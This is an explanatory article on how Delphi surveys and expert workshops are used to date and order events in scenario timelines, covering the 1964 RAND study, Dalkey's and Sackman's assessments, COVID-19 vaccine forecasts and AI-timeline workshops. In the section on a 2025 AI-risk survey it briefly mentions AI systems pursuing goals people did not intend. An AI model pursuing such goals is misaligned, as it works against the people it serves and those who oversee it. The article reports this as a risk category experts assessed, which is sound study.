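# Using Delphi surveys and expert workshops to find branching points and order events in scenario timelines

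## What is a scenario timeline, and what are experts asked to add?

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Military planners, oil companies and climate scientists write them, usually several at a time, to think through what they would do if events didn't go as they expect. A scenario timeline presents a scenario as an ordered series of events, usually with dates. Few people know enough to write a believable one alone, so writers often consult panels of experts.

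Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation (an American research institute), brought the word "scenario" into planning from theatre and film in the 1950s. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a war. He thought an analyst who worked through the sequence in detail could get a feeling for the points where events might branch.

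Millett (2009) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that teams at General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell took up the method around 1970 and began using "scenario" to mean a picture of an end state, whatever steps led there. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, analysed 77 published definitions and found that most describe a plausible story about the future of the outside world, one of a set of real alternatives. Both meanings survive in those definitions, where the word "event" appears 17 times and "state" 12 times. A scenario timeline follows Kahn's older meaning, in which the steps matter as much as the ending.

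### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a judgement about what is likely to happen, stated with a probability. For example, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* used expert interviews and a mathematical model to estimate a 50 percent chance of reaching a vaccine milestone by the end of April 2021.

Any single scenario may have a low probability, according to OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook. The *Working Group II* report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and says that "it is not a forecast". By the IPCC's definitions, a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". However, the IPCC (2007) noted that some studies call their best-guess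 forecasts scenarios.

An improbable scenario can still be useful. In the International Energy Agency's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), its chief energy economist, Tim Gould, wrote that none of the scenarios in the agency's yearly outlook is a forecast. One of them starts from a target, limiting global warming to 1.5C by 2100, and works backwards to what would have to happen. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, reported that the 2026 outlook kept this scenario but also found the world on course for at least 2.4C. A government can still use the scenario to see which steps are missing. Kahn thought that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion, if only by getting people to say why it was unrealistic.

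Planners still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, thinks they often should, partly because having to give a number makes people explain their judgement. Opponents reply that numbers make a story look like a prediction. They also say that, in their experience, a team can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is.

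A detailed timeline will nearly always be improbable as a whole, however careful its writer, which is a reason not to read it as a forecast. If a timeline has six events, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening provided the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The chance that they also happen on the stated dates is lower still. Single events are easier to judge, and an expert can reasonably give a date or a probability for one.

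### The parts of a timeline

The World Health Organization's *How are vaccines developed and produced?* (2025), for example, describes the usual steps that take a new vaccine from the laboratory to general use. Developers first test the vaccine in animals. If it triggers an immune response, they test it in people: a small number of volunteers in phase 1, several hundred in phase 2 and thousands in phase 3. Regulators then study the results and decide whether to authorise the vaccine. If they do, manufacturers increase production and health services can offer it to the public.

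A list of steps with a year beside each one is a small scenario timeline. The year is the event's absolute date. Relative order is the sequence of events, regardless of their years. For example, a phase 3 trial comes before approval, whether approval comes in 2031 or 2051.

A successful phase 3 trial is also a precondition for approval, meaning a development that must happen, or that people judge very likely must happen, before another can. One development can come before another without being a precondition for it. Health services often offer a scarce vaccine to the people at highest risk first, but a country with enough doses could offer it to everyone at once.

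Some pairs of events have no fixed order. A company might gamble on building its factory before approval, or wait until afterwards. A partial order fixes the sequence of some pairs and leaves others open. Custom can make a sequence look stricter than it is. The whole process can take over a decade, according to the WHO page, but for COVID-19, researchers worked on several phases in parallel and finished much faster.

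The phase 3 result is also a branching point, meaning an event or decision whose outcome sends the rest of a scenario down clearly different paths. If the vaccine works, the scenario continues to approval and mass production. If it fails, the developers go back to the laboratory, or a rival's vaccine takes the lead.

A timeline might contain the entry "2031: after a successful phase 3 trial, regulators approve the vaccine, and the disease begins to retreat." This entry contains four claims. An expert might accept some and reject others, so each claim needs its own question.

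| The writer's claim | Question for the expert | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| The event will happen | How likely is it that regulators will ever approve this vaccine? | A probability |
| It will happen at a certain time | If approval comes, in what year do you expect it? | A date, perhaps with an earliest and a latest |
| Something else must come first | Could regulators approve it without a successful phase 3 trial? What else would they need? | A list of preconditions, with reasons |
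| Other things change if it does not happen | If there is no approved vaccine by 2031, how common will the disease be in 2035? | A forecast that depends on a supposition |

Leaving out a question can spoil the answers to the others. For example, an expert who thinks an event will never happen has no sensible answer when asked only for its date.

For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists in June and July 2020 when they expected each of three milestones. According to McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, the group's best guesses were March 2021 for results from a field study with at least 5,000 participants, March or April 2021 for a vaccine for the people at highest risk, and September or October 2021 for a vaccine for the general public in the United States or Canada.

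These dates turned out to be too late. A follow-up paper, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022), records that American health workers received vaccines in mid-December 2020 and the general public in late spring 2021. The experts got the order right, but they deserve little credit for it because the researchers had picked three "temporally ordered" milestones before asking any questions.

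### Why experts, and how they answer

When there are many similar past cases, a forecaster can use them to work out how long things usually take, but long-range timelines often concern events with few precedents or none. Kane and colleagues turned to experts because the effort to make a COVID-19 vaccine was so unusual that the history of earlier vaccines might have been misleading. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a guide for health economists, recommends elicitation (drawing out expert judgements in a structured way) where empirical evidence is unsuitable or does not exist. Experts may also know things that nobody has published, such as how long a particular kind of factory takes to build.

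Experts' answers are still opinions, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists several old complaints about the method, including that expert opinions have low reliability and that experts cannot judge future events in relation to other developments. The second complaint is awkward for timelines because experts have to make that kind of judgment to assess a precondition or a branching point. The paper also cites a reply from the elicitation researcher Roger Cooke, who thinks many of these problems come from using the method badly.

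One common format is the Delphi survey, which became well known through a 1964 RAND study. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire and keep the answers anonymous. They then send everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, or for anybody to change their mind. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, describes a version in which the organisers finish by combining the last round of answers mathematically. A Delphi survey can include many people in different countries. However, the experts see one another's reasoning only in summary and can't easily ask what somebody meant. (The COVID-19 vaccine survey was simpler than a Delphi. Its authors kept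 it short to spare people who were busy developing vaccines.)

The other format is the expert workshop, a structured meeting in which a small group writes, compares or criticises scenarios. An expert can point out that a step is missing, and the group can work out where it belongs during the meeting. This makes workshops well suited to finding preconditions and branching points. A confident speaker can sway the group, so some organisers collect private answers first. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* also describes, experts make individual judgements before discussing them as a group, including their reasons for differing.

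### Reading the answers

Suppose seven experts give these years for the approval of a vaccine: 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060. The median is the middle date in chronological order, which is 2031. The average is 2036 because the one very late answer raises it. If that expert had answered 2100 instead of 2060, the average would rise by almost six years, but the median would not change.

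The interquartile range is the span holding the middle half of the answers. Here, one common method gives a range of 2029 to 2040, or 11 years. A wide range means the experts disagree. Kane and colleagues used the same measure for probabilities. Their specialists gave a median estimate of 40 percent for the chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, with an interquartile range of 23 to 51 percent.

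This range measures disagreement between experts, not how unsure each expert is. Seven experts could all write 2035 while each thought 2025 or 2055 was quite possible. The interquartile range would then be zero, which a reader might mistake for confidence. To measure individual uncertainty, the organisers have to ask about it. Kane and colleagues asked for a soonest and a latest date as well as a best guess. For a vaccine available to the general public, the typical soonest date in McGill Reporter's list is June 2021 and the typical latest is July 2022.

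A conditional forecast is one made assuming that some other event has or has not happened. "When will the public get a vaccine?" calls for an ordinary forecast, and adding "if the first large trial fails" makes the forecast conditional. The difference between an expert's two answers shows how much the expert thinks the trial matters, so conditional forecasts are a direct way to check a supposed branching point.

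An ordinary forecast is a blend of conditional ones. Say an expert gives the trial a 60 percent chance of success, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a public vaccine within a year if it succeeds but only 20 percent if it fails. The overall chance is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

or 56 percent. Somebody who hears only the 56 percent can't tell that the expert has two very different futures in mind. The COVID-19 survey had this limitation. Its authors asked for dates and for the chance of a failed trial, but they didn't ask how the dates would move if the trial failed.

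Relative order needs its own measure, because dates can be far apart while the sequence stays the same. Suppose three experts date the same three events:

| Expert | Phase 3 success | Approval | General use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| C | 2045 | 2050 | 2058 |

They disagree by 28 years about the date of general use but agree completely on the order of events. If expert panels generally agree more on order than on dates, a timeline writer could rely on them for the sequence and treat the years as much looser guesses. But this table is an easy case, since the rules for approving medicines practically dictate its order. A fair test needs pairs of events that could plausibly happen in either order.

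## How does a Delphi survey produce a dated list of events?

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is a useful example of the method because it includes the questionnaires in an appendix and discusses the organisers' mistakes at length. In this RAND study, Gordon and Helmer spent a year trying to find out what experts expected over the next fifty years. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those worked at RAND or advised it, so the panels were more a group of well-informed colleagues than a sample of the world's experts.

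Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. An average of 14.5 people per panel returned each one, so every date in the study is based on a small number of opinions.

### From suggestions to dates

In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that they thought "both urgently needed and feasible" in the next fifty years, rather than giving them a list of events. After merging similar suggestions, the organisers had 49 items, including reliable weather forecasts, controlled thermonuclear power and the breeding of intelligent animals for low-grade labour.

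The list can only contain events that a panelist thought of, and Gordon and Helmer accepted that they would miss the real surprises. They also tilted the list towards welcome developments by asking for what was urgently needed, which made panelists unlikely to name disasters.

In the second round, the organisers divided the future into periods, such as 1968 to 1972 and 1997 to 2013, and asked each expert to divide 100 percent probability among the periods for every item. They then estimated the year when each expert's running total reached 50 percent, and called this the "50%-year". Suppose an expert gave 30 percent to all the periods before 1997, 40 percent to 1997–2013 and 30 percent to anything later. The running total rises from 30 percent at the start of 1997 to 70 percent at the end of 2013. If the probability is spread evenly within that period, the total reaches 50 percent halfway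 through, in about 2005.

The 50% year is a halfway point, not necessarily the date the expert thinks most likely. It is useful in practice because it allows for doubt about whether the event will happen at all. An expert who thinks an event will probably never happen has no 50% year, and the organisers could count that answer as "never". They could still find the median, because that only requires putting the answers in order, but they couldn't calculate an average that included "never".

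The organisers sorted the experts' 50% years for each item and found the median and the quartiles, the two dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. They judged that 10 of the 49 items already showed reasonable agreement. In the third round they announced these to the panel and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. Their standard for agreement was generous, since the consensus they announced on reliable weather forecasts was "Not within 5 but within 35 years".

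That left 39 items. The organisers kept the 17 that they thought deserved more work. For each one, they told the panel how closely its members agreed so far and asked directly for two dates: the year by which the expert thought the event had a 50 percent chance of having happened, and the year by which the chance reached 90 percent. They asked experts with unusually early or late dates for their reasons. In the fourth round, they printed the majority's view next to the minority's reasons and asked for dates one last time.

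### One item through the rounds

The 49 items in the second round included "chemical control over heredity" and drugs that change people's personalities. The dates for both changed over the following rounds, but in different ways.

| Round | Control of heredity: median | Middle half of answers | Personality drugs: median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
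| 3 | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| 4 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

For heredity, the median moved seven years and then stayed there, while the interquartile range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. On the third questionnaire, the organisers summed up the panel's position on this item as "Consensus that it will occur; disagreement as to when". They gave the same summary for general immunisation against disease and for thermonuclear power. These summaries don't show whether the experts agreed on which of the three would come first.

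The question changed somewhat between rounds. By the third round, it had become the possibility of controlling hereditary defects through molecular engineering. In the fourth, the organisers asked about "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" and about only some defects. An expert who expected governments to ban the technique could therefore have answered "never" in the second round and 2000 in the fourth without changing their mind.

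The minority's reason on this item is more useful to a timeline writer than the small movement in the dates. Some experts thought the technique would come later than 2000 or never, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they could not reach, so somebody would first have to find a way to grow a foetus outside the womb. They stated this precondition only because the organisers asked people with late dates to explain their answers. The rest of the panel could respond only by moving their own dates, and the upper quartile then moved earlier, from 2015 to 2010, so the argument apparently persuaded few people. The final chart gives only the dates and omits the argument.

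The median date for personality drugs moved by 67 years in two rounds. The panel is unlikely to have learned enough about pharmacology in four months to explain that shift. The organisers suspected from the start that people had read the question in different ways, and they reworded it twice. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the more precise wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians. People had also joined and left the panel between rounds.

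### Reading the finished list

For the final chart, the organisers drew a bar for each event from the lower to the upper quartile, marked the median, and sorted the events by median date. The science panel's chart has 31 events, beginning with the economical desalination of sea water and ending with the use of telepathy in communications.

The result looks like a scenario timeline, but the experts had dated each event separately. The organisers never asked them which of two events they expected first. The sequence is a by-product of the medians, and in places it is a flimsy one:

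| Event | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
| General immunisation against disease | 1994 | 1983–2000 |

The three ranges overlap almost completely. Immunisation has the latest median, yet a quarter of the panel put its 50% year in 1983 or earlier, before three-quarters of the answers for weather control. A writer who put the three events in this order in a story would be relying on four-year gaps between medians, when the ranges are 13 to 20 years wide.

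Two panels also dated the same event, a direct link between a human brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence. Their medians were fairly close, at 2020 for the science panel and 2010 for the automation panel, but the science panel's interquartile range ran from 1990 to never and the automation panel's from 1985 to 2600.

Gordon and Helmer also turned the lists into descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. For each year, they took the most important items with earlier median dates and described them together as facts. Their description of 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translation and widely accepted personality drugs. Combining events this way is risky because an event with a median date of 1983 has, on the panel's own figures, little more than an even chance of having happened by 1984. A dozen such events are much less likely to have all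 happened, unless they tend to occur together. For 2100, the organisers did not claim that the panel agreed and offered the description only as a record of what thoughtful people found conceivable.

### Dates that depend on a decision

The weapons panel suggested 58 weapon systems, and 32 passed a check for feasibility and effectiveness. The organisers then asked this panel, but not the science panel, for two dates for most of the 32: one if governments carried on as they were, and one if they launched a crash programme to build the system as fast as possible. These are conditional forecasts, and the decision to launch a crash programme is a branching point.

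For more than half of the systems, the panel's medians implied that a crash programme would cut the waiting time by at least half. A single date for such a weapon would therefore hide most of what the experts knew. Their uncertainty was partly about engineering and partly about politics.

In the last round, the organisers asked for a date without specifying a policy assumption, so each expert had to judge how likely a crash programme was. Gordon and Helmer treated a narrower interquartile range as a more precise forecast. By that measure, these dates were typically about 30 percent less precise than the dates that assumed no change in policy. Gordon and Helmer attributed the difference to the experts also having to guess what governments would do.

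Oddly, a few of the unconditional dates had a later median than either of the conditional ones. If a weapon would arrive in 1975 with a crash programme and in 1985 without one, an expert who isn't sure which will happen should name a date between them. The organisers thought the panel had probably answered the conditional questions as if somebody had already decided to build the weapon. When asked for an unconditional date, the panel then allowed for the possibility that nobody would build it. A timeline writer who asks experts when something that needs funding will happen could have the same problem.

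### How disagreement shrank, and how it grew with distance

Across the questions the organisers repeated on the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the final interquartile range was typically about five-eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least, ending at 73 percent of its original range, and the science panel converged most, ending at 60 percent.

These figures slightly overstate the method's success, because the organisers had dropped a number of questions that looked unimportant and had produced wildly different answers. Nobody knows whether opinions on those would have converged. Opinions also stayed divided on some of the questions they repeated. The space panel, for example, agreed that people would mine and manufacture rocket propellant on the Moon, but its dates still ranged from 1980 to 2020.

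Experts might change a date between rounds for several reasons, and only some of them involve better judgement. For example, they might understand the question better. The automation panel was asked about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round, the organisers explained that comprehending meant being able to answer printed questions in English, and the interquartile range of the panel's dates fell from 40 years to 16. The panel had also seen more feedback by then, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

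Another reason is that the world changed between questionnaires. The organisers asked the war panel in June 1963 and again in January 1964 how likely a major war was. None of the people who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the typical cut was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought that the events of those seven months had made people more optimistic. When questionnaires are two months apart, changes in the answers can reflect the news as well as the panel's reasoning.

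The study's most useful finding for timelines may be about the disagreement that remained. For events with a median date up to 2020, the final interquartile range was, on average, about as long as the wait for the event. The median also tended to sit about a third of the way along the range, because late dates trailed off further than early ones. If the median is *x* years away, the rule puts the quartiles at roughly

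*x* − *x*/3 = 2*x*/3 and *x* + 2*x*/3 = 5*x*/3

years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, which was 36 years off in 1964, this gives 24 and 60 years, or 1988 and 2024. The rule is an average over several hundred opinions of very different kinds, and it failed for near-term space flights, where the experts knew the official timetable and gave very similar dates. Still, it suggests that a scenario writer should expect experts to disagree by about twenty years over something twenty years away, and shouldn't take that as a sign that the survey went badly.

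The 90 percent dates give some idea of how unsure each expert was, which an interquartile range can't show. The time until an expert's 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times the time until their 50 percent date. So an expert who gave an event a 50 percent chance of happening within 20 years would usually give it a 90 percent chance of happening within about 36 years.

### Better judgement or conformity?

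Nobody in 1964 could check whether the fourth-round dates were more accurate than the second-round ones. Dalkey (1969), who had helped develop the method at RAND in the 1950s, avoided this problem in *The Delphi Method* by using questions with known answers. He asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers, but they knew enough to make a sensible guess. After the first round they saw the group's median and quartiles, and then guessed again.

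A single round of anonymous answers, with no feedback, already provides some of the benefit of asking a group. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. Accuracy also improved on average with group size, up to groups of 29, the largest that Dalkey used.

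Feedback improved the answers a little. Dalkey compared the first and second rounds on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64 percent of the changes were improvements. Giving people time to think again did not have this effect. In two experiments, students answered the questions twice without seeing anyone else's answers. The median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine in the first experiment, and improved on four and worsened on seven in the second.

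Students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it, and they were usually near the median already. Those who changed mostly moved towards the median, so the group's average shifted towards the more accurate answers. This could happen without anyone learning anything about telephones, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement. Dalkey also found that, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. This effect was much weaker than the influence of the median.

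In the first round, agreement was a sign of accuracy, since the more the students disagreed about a question, the further off their median tended to be. After feedback, their answers were much closer together but only slightly more accurate, and the average error for any given amount of disagreement was larger than in the first round. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. If the same thing happens with dates, the final interquartile range will make a timeline look more certain than it should, and the first-round range is the better guide to how much the experts know.

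In one experiment, Dalkey asked students with extreme answers to explain them and passed the explanations on to the group. The final answers were no more accurate than when the group saw only the median and quartiles. This casts doubt on the exchange of arguments that many people value in Delphi, but the result may not apply to experts. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few good reasons to offer. On the science panel, the minority argued that nobody could reach the embryo, a specific point that others might have overlooked.

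### Sackman's attack

Five years later RAND, which had invented the method, published a much harsher assessment of it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until somebody had shown that it worked. He thought the consensus it produced was mostly an illusion. He argued that showing people the group's median in effect tells them the "correct" answer, and that anyone who holds out can expect another tedious questionnaire.

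He compared the process to a 1936 social psychology experiment in which Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light. The light seemed to wander because there was nothing to compare it with. People's estimates of its movement differed widely when they judged it on their own, but converged within a few rounds once they heard one another's estimates, even though the light had never moved.

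Sackman also described a 1930s study by McGregor, who asked people to forecast how many members the American Communist Party would have in 1936. The true figure for the year before was 35,100. When people had no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. A group that saw the correct past figures gave answers mostly between 33,000 and 38,000. But when McGregor supplied figures five times too large, people agreed almost as closely, giving answers of 160,000 to 180,000.

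Both experiments show that people will converge on something false, but not that Delphi panels usually do. In McGregor's study the experimenter chose the misleading number, while the median in a Delphi survey comes from the panel's own independent first answers, which reflect whatever the experts know. Dalkey's students moved towards the truth more often than away from it. Delphi panels become more like the people in Sherif's dark room the further ahead an event lies, because the experts have less to go on apart from one another. Panels can also converge on a wrong answer about nearer events. Sackman mentions an early Delphi survey on the 1952 American presidential election, in which seven panelists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost.

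His complaints about the questions are harder to answer. A typical question describes a vague class of events in one sentence, so each expert can imagine a different event. One survey, for example, asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. The answer could be the sixteenth century for printed books, the 1920s for radio or after 2000 for home computer services. Experts may therefore give different dates only because they imagined different events, or give the same date by coincidence. Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for things that would happen gradually.

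Sackman also sharply criticized how little thought panelists gave their answers. As a panelist in a Delphi survey run by Bell Canada, he timed himself and finished 207 questions in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds each. He told the director that he had no confidence in his answers. Dalkey's students did best with about half a minute per question, but they were recalling half-remembered facts. Estimating when artificial life will arrive probably takes longer.

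Dalkey and Sackman disagreed less about face-to-face discussion than their tone suggests. In one of Dalkey's experiments, anonymous questionnaires beat discussion on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. He gave more weight to a study by Campbell, in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them and the discussion groups on two. Sackman replied that Campbell's discussion groups were bound to do badly because they had no leader and a rigid timetable. He pointed to a study by Farquhar in which people who met in person made much better estimates for a complicated software project. Neither man had enough evidence for a general rule, as Sackman acknowledged when he said that the better approach might depend on the problem.

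A later paper, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, argues more modestly that a long-range forecast can be useful even if it is very uncertain, provided it separates genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. This suggests that a fair way to judge convergence in a Delphi survey is by its cause. Experts who move closer together because the organisers have explained what "comprehends" means have cleared up a confusion unrelated to the future. But if they move closer only because they have seen the median, the uncertainty is still there and the survey has stopped measuring it. Organisers can help readers tell the difference by keeping the wording fixed after a trial run and publishing the first round's answers along with the last.

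### Delphi surveys now

Many organisers have since changed the format. A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Experts answer online, immediately see the others' answers and comments, and can revise their own answers until the survey closes. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, used this format in spring 2020 to ask 110 experts how COVID-19 would affect European football. The researchers had about five weeks to prepare, and a survey with two months between rounds would have been too slow to be useful to clubs in the middle of a lockdown. Well over half of the experts joined more than three weeks after the launch, which would have been difficult with fixed rounds.

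They also took more care over their questions than the RAND team had. They interviewed 15 experts first, then met 17 times to refine 15 statements. Next to each statement they printed two arguments for it and two against, so that everyone started from the same information. For some statements they asked how likely an event was by 2022, and for others they left the timing open. They regretted mixing the two because it made the results much harder to analyse, and they advise others to choose one form.

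In a real-time Delphi survey, the first experts to answer see very little feedback and the last see a great deal, so the later ones may be more likely to conform to the group. An organiser can reduce this problem by recording each expert's first answer before showing them the group's.

Large surveys still use fixed rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 AI risks, from fraud and false information to weapons development. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments explaining them, along with summaries.

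The survey fixed a period of five years, up to 2030, and asked how bad the harm from each risk would be, whereas the 1964 survey named an event and asked for a date. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, much as the RAND panel had spread its percentages over periods of time. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A writer can't use these answers to place an event in a particular year, but can use them to check whether experts would find it far-fetched for the event to happen before 2030. For most of these risks they would not, since they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm in that time if companies and governments did nothing new.

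The experts gave lower estimates when asked to suppose that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent under present policies and about 12 percent with the precautions. For catastrophe from the competitive race between developers, the estimate fell from about 17 percent to 7. As with the crash programmes of 1964, much of the forecast depends on people's decisions. However, the supposition about precautions was loosely worded, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have had different precautions in mind.

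The change in answers between rounds is harder to judge. The paper concentrates on the panel's final views and has no equivalent of the five-eighths figure from 1964 to show how far opinions converged. The organisers also filled in each expert's previous answers in advance, which saved the experts a lot of work but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. If few experts changed their answers, they may have been confident in them or too busy to revise them.

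The paper is more informative about where the experts had and hadn't agreed by the end. Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. On a five-point scale, at least 90 percent of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent exactly on it. The experts reached consensus in 81 percent of the cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They agreed that the public and the users of AI were highly vulnerable, but disagreed about most of the groups rated in between.

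The experts remained furthest apart on the probability of catastrophe. Most thought substantial harm was likely, but their estimates for catastrophe still differed sharply after three rounds. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend, than about risks like cybercrime, where they could start from past cases. They also disagreed about which risks mattered most. When each expert chose three, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists.

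One item was ambiguous, a problem Gordon and Helmer would have recognised. The organisers included harm to AI systems among the 24 risks, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale directly covered AI systems. Some experts rated the harm to machines and others the harm to humans, and the comments showed that several were expressing doubts about the question. Because they had collected written reasons as well as numbers, Saeri and colleagues were able to leave the item out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low score as a sign that experts thought it unimportant.

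The choice of panel also matters. The RAND organisers worried that their experts had answered questions outside their own fields, and suggested asking people to rate their own competence. Dalkey tried this with his students and found that those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than the whole group. The AI survey let experts choose the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered on each one. That probably kept out some uninformed guesses, and claiming to work on a risk such as cyberattacks is a better qualification than feeling confident about an answer. But people who specialise in a danger may also worry about it most, and further rounds with the same panel would not correct for that.

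## How do small workshops write and test a timeline?

Workshop participants can write the whole sequence of events themselves and criticise it on the spot, whereas a Delphi panel usually leaves the organisers to put its dates in order.

The simplest format is a writing session followed by criticism. In *Vignettes workshop*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asked people to write plausible histories of the future and then pick out the implausible parts of each other's. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Comments like this point out gaps in a story but don't show how much each gap matters. A reader might object to six things in a timeline, only one of which would change their own forecast.

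### Supposing that the story comes true

A three-hour written conversation in November 2023, published in *AI Timelines* by Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, provided a better test. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil had all spent hundreds of hours studying when AI would transform the world, and they still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs then done remotely was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

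Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario running from early 2024 to late 2026. He meant it as a thought experiment, and its events came somewhat faster than he expected them to in reality. He asked the others to suppose it was coming true and to give, after each stage, their probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can) by 2027.

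| The scenario has come true through | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions of people treat AI as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
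| 5. AI does nearly all the AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probability rises fairly steadily. She said the whole story seemed plausible, but she was mainly unsure whether each stage would take more computing power or more tinkering than Kokotajlo allowed. Erdil's probability hardly moves for three stages and then jumps by 65 percentage points at the fifth. Arguing that chatbots were about to improve would not persuade him that AGI was near, because he could suppose that they had improved and still doubt it.

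The answers also reveal something that nobody asked about. A person's overall probability of AGI by 2027 has to be at least as large as the part of it that runs through the scenario. If *p* is the chance Erdil gave to the first four stages happening on schedule, then

0.06 ≥ *p* × 0.30, so *p* ≤ 0.20

If his numbers were consistent, he must have thought there was at most a 20 percent chance of getting that far by then. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 27 percent for Cotra and 56 percent for Kokotajlo. So they disagreed about how likely the stages were as well as about what would follow from them.

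However, Erdil's big jump depended partly on Kokotajlo's description of the AI at stage 5 as "basically doing all the work by itself". When another participant was surprised by the 95 percent, Erdil explained that he had pictured an AI that could run almost the whole company. If it could do only the research, his estimate would be far below 95 percent and might not change at all from stage 4. More than two years later, some of the participants looked back at the scenario, unsure whether the world had reached stage 3 or stage 4. Erdil couldn't remember what he had taken stage 4 to mean, but thought he must have imagined something more impressive than what had happened.

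In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland says that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses to consider. Detail is better for a stage-by-stage test, because readers are supposing that the stage has happened. It therefore does little harm if the stage is improbable, whereas a vague stage leaves readers answering different questions. Too much detail is also a problem, because if a stage contains ten developments, nobody can tell which one affected a reader's answer.

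### The 2024 workshop

Lifland and his colleagues built a workshop around this idea in 2024. In the first session, each participant wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the second, they reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. The third session was for open discussion and more revision.

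The groups mainly asked each reader what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen another person's scenario come true through stage X. This median is the year by which that reader thinks superintelligence is 50% likely, not the middle of the group's dates. Asking for a date, rather than about 2027, also picks up disagreement between people who all expect superintelligence much later.

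Suppose Ana has written a scenario that ends with superintelligence in 2032, and Ben and Chloe are reading it. The numbers are invented.

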